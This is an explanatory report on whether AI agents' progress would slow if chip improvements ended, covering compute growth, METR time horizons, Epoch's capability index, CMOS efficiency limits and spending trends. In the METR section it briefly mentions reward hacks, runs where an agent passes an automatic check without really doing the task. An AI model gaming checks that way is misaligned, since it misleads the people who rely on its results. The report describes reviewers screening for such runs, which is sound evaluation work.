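# Would progress in AI agents stall when hardware gains run out?

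## What hardware contributes to AI agents and how their progress is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Given a bug report, for example, an agent might search the code, run the tests, read the error messages, edit a file and rerun the tests until they pass. Agents have improved very quickly in the 2020s, and the computing power behind them has grown quickly too. Companies have bought far more chips, and each generation of chips has done more calculation per dollar and per unit of energy. Chips may not keep improving, and people disagree about what would happen to agents if they stopped. Some expect agents' progress to slow in proportion to computing power. Others expect better software to sustain progress, or new kinds of computer to replace today's chips. A fourth view is that the real limit is how developers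 train AI, not hardware.

### Where an agent uses computing power

An AI agent has a model at its core, usually a large language model, which a developer makes by training a neural network on huge amounts of text and other data. A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the result of each action back as input so that the model can output the next one.

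Building and running AI agents takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers use training compute to make a model. Before a large training run, they also use experimental compute for trial runs, mostly smaller ones, to find out which methods work. The finished model uses inference compute whenever it runs. Agents need a lot of inference compute because a long task can take hundreds of steps, and the model has to run at every step.

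The three uses draw largely on the same kinds of chips, so cheaper chips help all of them. Outsiders know most about the training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also covered experiments for four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, by adding up the hardware, energy and staff costs of their whole development. But the long-running growth trends and the breakdown below cover training compute.

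### What makes compute grow

The compute in a training run is a product of three factors:

training compute = price-performance × spending on chips × length of use

Price-performance is how many calculations per second a dollar of hardware buys. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too, so the fair way to divide credit among them is on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition.

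According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The remaining growth, about 3.4-fold a year (5 / 1.49), comes from higher spending and longer training runs. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a log scale (log 1.49 / log 5).

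The remaining three quarters of the growth in compute comes from longer training runs and spending on more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year. It attributes about a third of the growth in compute to this, though 1.4-fold out of the 4.8-fold annual growth it measured at the time is closer to a fifth on a log scale.

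| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 25% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Spending on chips (the remainder) | about 2.4× | 54% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

These shares are rough because the growth rates cover different years and developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 4- to 6-fold for growth in training compute and 1.36- to 1.66-fold for growth in price-performance. Combining the extremes of those intervals gives a hardware share between 17% and 37%. Even at 37%, most of the growth in training compute has come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

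If hardware price-performance stopped improving tomorrow and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a tenfold increase would take about 23 months instead of 17. Longer training runs should also stop contributing to that growth, whatever happens to chips, because Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

Hardware gains are less steady than the averages suggest. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers kept purchasing the same generation of Nvidia chips, and then roughly doubled each year as the next generation, Blackwell, replaced it. Compute still grew fast during the lull because buyers spent more. By Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $27 billion in the second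 quarter of 2024, a sevenfold increase in constant dollars. Higher spending can therefore make up for a lull in hardware gains, but such an increase is harder to repeat from a larger base, and by the end of 2025 buyers were spending about $60 billion a quarter.

The total supply of AI chips is a further constraint. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The compute used to train a single leading model can grow faster than that only while developers keep lengthening their training runs or giving them a larger share of all the chips.

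### Four things people mean by "hardware gains run out"

Strictly, hardware gains are improvements in price-performance and in energy efficiency, the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Buying more of the same chips is not a hardware gain. But in discussions of AI, "hardware gains run out" can refer to any of four events, which would have quite different effects.

One constraint on hardware gains is a physical limit on energy efficiency. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat, and for decades engineers got more operations out of each joule largely by shrinking the transistors in CMOS, the silicon technology behind almost all present chips. At some point, neither shrinking transistors nor redesigning chips will help much. That limit would be permanent for CMOS, but it might not apply to computers that work on another principle.

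Price-performance can stall well before chips reach physical limits. New chips have become more expensive as well as faster. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. If prices rose as fast as performance, buyers would gain nothing from a better chip. Prices also depend on the seller's margin. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar that Google spent on its own TPU v6e chip bought 3.6 trillion. Epoch AI attributes the low average to Nvidia's high margins. Competition could therefore end this kind of stall without new physics.

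Spending can stop growing while chips keep improving. This would remove the largest factor in the table, but compute would still grow. With a flat budget and price-performance still rising 1.49-fold a year, each year's money would buy about 50% more compute than the last. Investors might also pull back because hardware had stalled, in which case neither spending nor hardware would add to compute growth.

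The last possibility is a shortage of electricity or factory capacity, which makes developers wait even if they have the money and the chips are good. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, in about two years. Such a shortage delays growth but caps it only if power plants and chip factories never catch up.

### Better algorithms, effective compute and scaling laws

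Compute explains only part of the progress in AI agents, because developers keep finding ways to do more with it. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods, such as a better network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data, that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, a developer can use half as much, or use the full amount to train a model that would previously have needed twice as much.

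Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 30-fold a year, and better chips would supply only about 12% of that growth on a log scale. Without better chips, effective compute would still grow about 20-fold a year.

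That sum is not a forecast, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with less new hardware to test them on. Whether they would is one of the main points in dispute.

How much capability does extra compute buy? The usual answer is a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs of different sizes. In training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss falls along a smooth curve:

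L = E + a / C^b

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss that would remain for any model, because some of the text is unpredictable. For language models b is small. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss above E by about 11%, and cutting what remains by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

Steady progress along this curve therefore needs compute that grows exponentially. If compute grew by a constant amount each year instead of a constant multiple, the gains would keep shrinking but never reach zero. Better algorithms shift the curve, so that a given loss takes less physical compute. Inference compute follows a similar pattern. When OpenAI let its early reasoning model o1 think for longer, accuracy on coding problems rose by roughly the same amount each time its thinking time was multiplied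 by the same factor.

But the loss measures how well a model predicts text. Users of an agent want to know whether it will finish the job, and no equation reliably predicts that from the loss. Researchers therefore have to measure agents directly, and two measures of progress are the most common.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

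METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. The version called Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable human times, as it did for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

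Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR combines each model with a scaffold and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the automatic check without really doing the work. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

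A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, which then had a measured horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who already knows the code.

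METR used its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks to estimate a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a wide interval of about 3 to 12 hours. Growth has also sped up, with a doubling time of 196 days (about seven months) in METR's trend since 2019, 131 days in the fit for models since 2023, and 89 days in the fit since 2024.

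By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports its finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment. It also reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month doubling time.

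The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every variation tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that some doublings are harder than others.

### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

The time horizon is based on one set of mostly technical tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. This is difficult because no test stays useful for long. Early models score near zero on hard tests, later models score near 100% on easy ones, and models from different years often lack scores on the same tests.

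Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows its solution from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Under item response theory, the expected score depends on the gap between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test. For the ECI this amounts to:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the whole table of results. If models that do well on other benchmarks fail one, its estimated difficulty is higher, and a good score on it counts for more. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a capability score.

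The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum score. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, top the index in late 2026. The best score is rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to gain 20 points, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

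That rate dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. Blackwell chips began to spread in the same period, so the timing alone does not show how much of the speed-up came from software and how much from hardware. The two measures roughly agree on the pace. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, not far from METR's 3.6.

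### Slowdown, pause and ceiling

"Stall" can mean a slowdown, a pause or a ceiling on these scales. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate. If METR's doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, agents' progress would have slowed, although their time horizon would still more than triple every year. In a pause, progress stops until some input grows again, as when scores stay flat for two years and then rise once new data centers open. A ceiling is a level that more of the same inputs would not raise. For example, a developer trains an agent with ten times the compute, and it still fails the same tasks. A pause and a ceiling look the same on a graph while the inputs stay fixed.

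## How much improvement is left in today's chips and in spending on them

Today's chips are probably more than a decade from their physical limit, but some of the largest sources of recent improvement are nearly used up. Spending on chips has contributed more to the growth of compute than better chips have, and it will probably slow first.

### Why shrinking transistors no longer does it all

Shrinking transistors once made chips cheaper and faster as well as more efficient. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a factory prints billions of them on each silicon wafer. Processing a wafer cost little more when its transistors were smaller, so fitting twice as many on it nearly halved the cost of each. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

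Smaller transistors also used less energy. The energy of one switch is proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the transistor holds per volt. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage together. If both fall by 30%, C also falls by 30%, and the energy per switch falls by about two thirds (0.7³ = 0.34). Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area and each switches about 1.4 times as fast, yet the chip gives off no more heat per square millimeter.

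This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so lowering the voltage leaves less difference between "on" and "off", and more current leaks through transistors that are off. Leakage grew from about 0.01% of the power used for switching in chips with one-micrometer features to roughly 10% at 100 nanometers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts. Engineers can fit more transistors on a chip, but they then have to remove more heat from it.

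Koomey's law describes the long-run trend in energy efficiency. From 1946 to 2000, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years, a gain of about 59% a year. Since then, they have doubled every 2.7 years, a gain of about 29% a year.

### Where the recent gains came from

AI chips have improved faster than that slower rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that energy efficiency doubled about every two years. The older *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that it doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year, so the 40% figure may be high for a long forecast.

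In the slides for a talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, showed that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. He broke this gain down into factors, which the last column of the table below converts into shares on a log scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower number precision | 32× | 41% |
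| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2× | 8% |

Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 4, which helps a lot because the circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. But engineers can halve 4 bits only twice before reaching a single bit, and a neural network may stop working properly before then.

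The gain from complex instructions is also hard to repeat. A chip has to fetch and decode each instruction before carrying it out, and for a single multiplication this overhead took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cut the overhead to about 16% of the energy used for the arithmetic, so removing the rest would save little.

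Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, but it helps only if the developer has first set many of the model's weights to zero. Larger chips add speed without making computing cheaper or more efficient. Nvidia's B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each as big as a chip-making machine can print, so buyers must pay for and power twice as much silicon. This is one reason the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest, and why efficiency rose only 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold.

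About 70% of the gain therefore came from lower precision and better instructions, where little improvement is left. Dally still expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make chips another ten times more efficient. That would be enough to sustain gains of 40% a year for about seven years.

Epoch AI estimates a 49% annual rise in price-performance, measured in bit-operations. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same on this measure, so the rise does not simply reflect shorter numbers. The estimate is based on only 12 quarters of sales.

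Agents also depend on memory. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Chip makers have sped up this reading by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks next to the processor in the same package. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of this high-bandwidth memory and can read 8 terabytes a second. Dally's breakdown leaves memory out, and so do most figures for operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that takes into account memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Hardware has therefore improved faster for agents than figures for operations per second suggest.

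The supply of stacked memory is limited, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, ahead of the processors.

### The physical limit on energy efficiency

Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule a CMOS chip could ever perform. Their starting point is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information:

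E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. For example, an adder given 2 and 3 outputs 5, and nobody can work out the inputs from the 5 alone.

Real chips use far more than this minimum. Ho and colleagues split the energy of one operation into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging wires:

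energy per operation = (Q × N) + (c × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of transistors that switch, c is the capacitance per meter of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. They assume that each switch charges one wire, so N appears in both parts.

A switch that used only the Landauer minimum would often flip by accident, because heat jostles the charges that hold the bit. Reliable switching takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy, and Ho and colleagues allow a range from 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules. They estimate N from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, so N is at least 30. Real chips also need control circuits, and Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has at least ten times as many transistors per multiplication as the simplest circuit. The upper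 end of the range for N is therefore 3,000.

Wires probably use more energy than transistors in modern chips. Shrinking a transistor cuts its capacitance, but the capacitance of a meter of wire barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Ho and colleagues allow for up to a tenfold reduction. They also assume that the length of wire per transistor could fall from about 240 nanometers in the H100 to between 12.5 and 190, and that the voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Voltage matters most because energy depends on its square, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy for wiring 49-fold.

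Chip makers greatly reduced current leakage in the 2010s with FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around the channel that carries the current. Ho and colleagues cite figures implying that 80 billion of these transistors, as many as the H100 has, would leak only about 0.01 watts in total, compared with the 700 watts the H100 draws. They therefore leave leakage out of the formula.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and calculated the limit each time. The typical limit was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. They assume a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which makes the limit 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so the limit is about 207 times higher.

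Ho and colleagues give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold for the limit, which is roughly one standard deviation on either side of their central estimate. If the results follow a bell curve on a log scale, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside that range.

If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the central estimate of a 207-fold improvement would last 16 years, until about 2039. A 50-fold improvement would last 12 years and a 1,000-fold improvement 21. If efficiency doubled only every three years, the central estimate would last 23 years. Some of the improvement has already happened, and three years at 40% would leave about a 75-fold improvement at the end of 2026.

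Those dates assume that chips improve at a steady rate until they hit the limit, but progress will more likely slow as they approach it. A 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projected that by 2037 voltage would fall only to 0.6 volts, the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers, and the capacitance of wires would not improve. With those values and N at 300, the middle of its range on a log scale, the formula gives only about 11 times the H100's efficiency. Gains of 40% a year would reach that level by about 2030. With N at 30, the formula gives about 110 times the H100's efficiency. How long the gains last depends heavily on whether engineers can simplify the circuits around each multiplication, though simpler circuits also make a chip less versatile.

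Performance per dollar could keep rising after energy efficiency stops improving. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price. Hardware could therefore become about ten times cheaper before electricity cost as much as the chips.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, also estimates that the present technology can improve by about two orders of magnitude. Forethought took that figure from Epoch AI, where Ho and Erdil worked, so it does not confirm the 207-fold estimate. Forethought's own estimate covers chips of any design that still erase bits. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, and Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.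 It puts today's chips at about 10^13, some six orders of magnitude lower.

Six orders of magnitude is an extreme upper bound because it leaves no energy for moving data along wires and no margin for reliability. The reliability margin alone would reduce the bound by one or two orders of magnitude. Getting near the bound would require hardware different from today's digital CMOS.

### The case that growth can continue to 2030

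Physics therefore leaves room for growth into the 2030s, but someone has to pay for the chips, house them and power them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argued that this is feasible until 2030. If trends held, the largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models did when the report was written, on clusters costing about $200 billion.

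Epoch AI estimated that one training run uses about 2.5% of the world's AI chips, which leaves room for a 40-fold increase. If training runs grow twice as fast as the total stock of chips, a single run would need every chip in the world in about five years. In practice the limit would come sooner, since companies also need chips to serve their customers.

Epoch AI said that growth could slow, and that the most likely reasons included a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

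Most of the inputs were still growing fast in 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for the power capacity of a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The second rate is about 1.4 times the first, which matches the 40% annual gain in energy efficiency. If efficiency stopped improving, power capacity at the largest sites would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year, instead of 2.3-fold, to sustain the same growth in compute.

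### Longer waits for factories and power

Epoch AI was less optimistic in a separate analysis, which argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

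Longer lead times also delay investment. Investors are likely to fund one step, see whether the resulting models make money and then decide on the next, because few would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. At the growth rate Epoch AI used, 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected this around 2035.

The slowdown had not shown up in the leading companies' budgets by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, according to Epoch AI. Companies can also build data centers faster than usual, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch AI itself expected that developers could keep increasing training compute for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

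There are still signs of strain. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Local opposition could lengthen the delays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that AI shares fell sharply after US voters backed limits on data centers in the November 2026 midterm elections.

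### When the money might stop growing

The best-known argument that spending will be the limit is *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the systems used to train leading models was on course to rise about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost was rising about 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2026. If that continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov does not think anyone would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

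Compute is projected to increase 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If budgets then stayed flat and price-performance rose 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold a year, it would take 19 years.

Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One pointed out that if demand grew more slowly, chip sellers would have to accept lower profit margins, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that removing those margins might cut costs by 60% at most, saving less than three of the 22 years. The same reader expected chip production to keep growing by about 30% a year and compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year as a result, which would still be less than half the present pace on a log scale.

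So far the hardware has kept up with Nesov's projection. Nesov expected a 2026 system with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached a similar date by a different method. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only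 if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Capital spending is still rising, but companies can no longer pay for it out of their own earnings. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Over the same year, their combined free cash flow, the money left after such investments, fell by 70%. Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated was growing 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

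Companies have turned to outside money. Alphabet, Google's parent, announced an $80 billion share sale in June 2026, and Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds that March (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*).

Lenders were still willing to finance AI compute that summer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. It concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But larger companies backed most of that debt. Broadcom partly guaranteed most of the chip loans, and that portion paid 5.75% interest, while the portion without a guarantee paid 8.5%. The lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, so the guarantee does not explain the whole gap. The nearly $50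 billion is also small next to the $720–740 billion that the four companies in Fitzgerald's count plan to spend in 2026.

*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes a week in November 2026 when the Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Interest rates on ten-year US government bonds were near 5%, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. Croucher thinks investors were judging how companies pay for AI rather than AI itself. Part of the fall was due to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive.

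A fall in share prices does not immediately cut spending. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. In October, before the worst of the sell-off, executives said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion that year, about 37% more than in 2026. Spending would then grow at about half its recent rate. Combined with a 49% gain in price-performance, this spending would buy roughly twice as much new compute as in 2026, compared with recent growth of 2.5-fold a year.

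Rapid growth in spending could therefore plausibly end in about 2029, the date Nesov gives, but the timing depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. A few more years of such growth would pay for systems that now look unaffordable.

The table lists the sources of growth in the order they are likely to slow, and all its dates are rough. The date for longer training runs assumes that a run took three and a half months in 2024 (Nesov's figure) and that developers will not train for much more than a year.

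| Source of growth | Recent pace | What would slow it | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centers | Up 84% in a year at four large companies | Spending exceeds cash flow, and borrowing costs more | Slower growth from 2027, little growth after about 2029 unless AI revenue keeps multiplying |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× a year | Runs approach a year in length | About 2028 |
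| Leading developers' share of all AI chips | Their compute grows about a third faster than the world's | Few chips left to take over from other users | 2028–2030 |
| Lower precision and better instructions | About 70% of Nvidia's gain over 12 years (log scale) | Few bits left to remove and little overhead left to save | Around 2030 |
| Energy efficiency of CMOS chips | 1.4× a year | Energy used by wires and switches | Slower in the 2030s, with a limit around 2039 (range 2035–2044) |

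## The view that agents improve only as fast as computing power grows

The simplest expectation is that if compute growth slows, agents' progress slows by the same proportion. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of agents' time horizon. These rates are on a log scale, so halving them would reduce compute growth from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, and the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

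Whitfill and colleagues think better algorithms would not make up for even part of a slowdown in computing growth, because developers need compute to find them. This is a strong claim, since better algorithms contribute at least as much to effective compute as extra chips do.

### How the model links agents to compute

The model has two equations. One relates the time horizon to effective compute:

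Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve, and economists use the same form to model how whole economies produce ideas:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, and λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when developers can run more experiments. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed amount of experimental compute would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. Whitfill and colleagues assume β is above zero, so in their model the percentage shrinks as the easy improvements run out.

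Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve slowly, the top of that fraction grows faster than the bottom, and progress speeds up. If they improve quickly, the bottom grows faster, and progress slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where top and bottom grow equally fast:

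growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

The time horizon depends on A and C together, so its growth is:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow as fast as the total, and the two results combine into one:

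growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of compute

As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ has been constant, citing the steady growth of both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute until 2025.

The history alone does not prove that compute was the cause. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years look proportional, and OpenAI's staff also grew about 1.6-fold a year. The causal claim comes from assuming that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute from its present fivefold rate would cut the growth of the time horizon by only a little over a quarter.

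Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone. When they added human researchers as a second input, with staff still growing at the usual rate, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Whether AI researchers could make up for missing compute is a separate dispute.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

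If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

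The fit used 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark but a single slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not explain (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The line leveled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text regardless of size, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

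The slope, γ, was about 0.45. With algorithms fixed, ten times the training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the time horizon would take about 4.6 times the compute.

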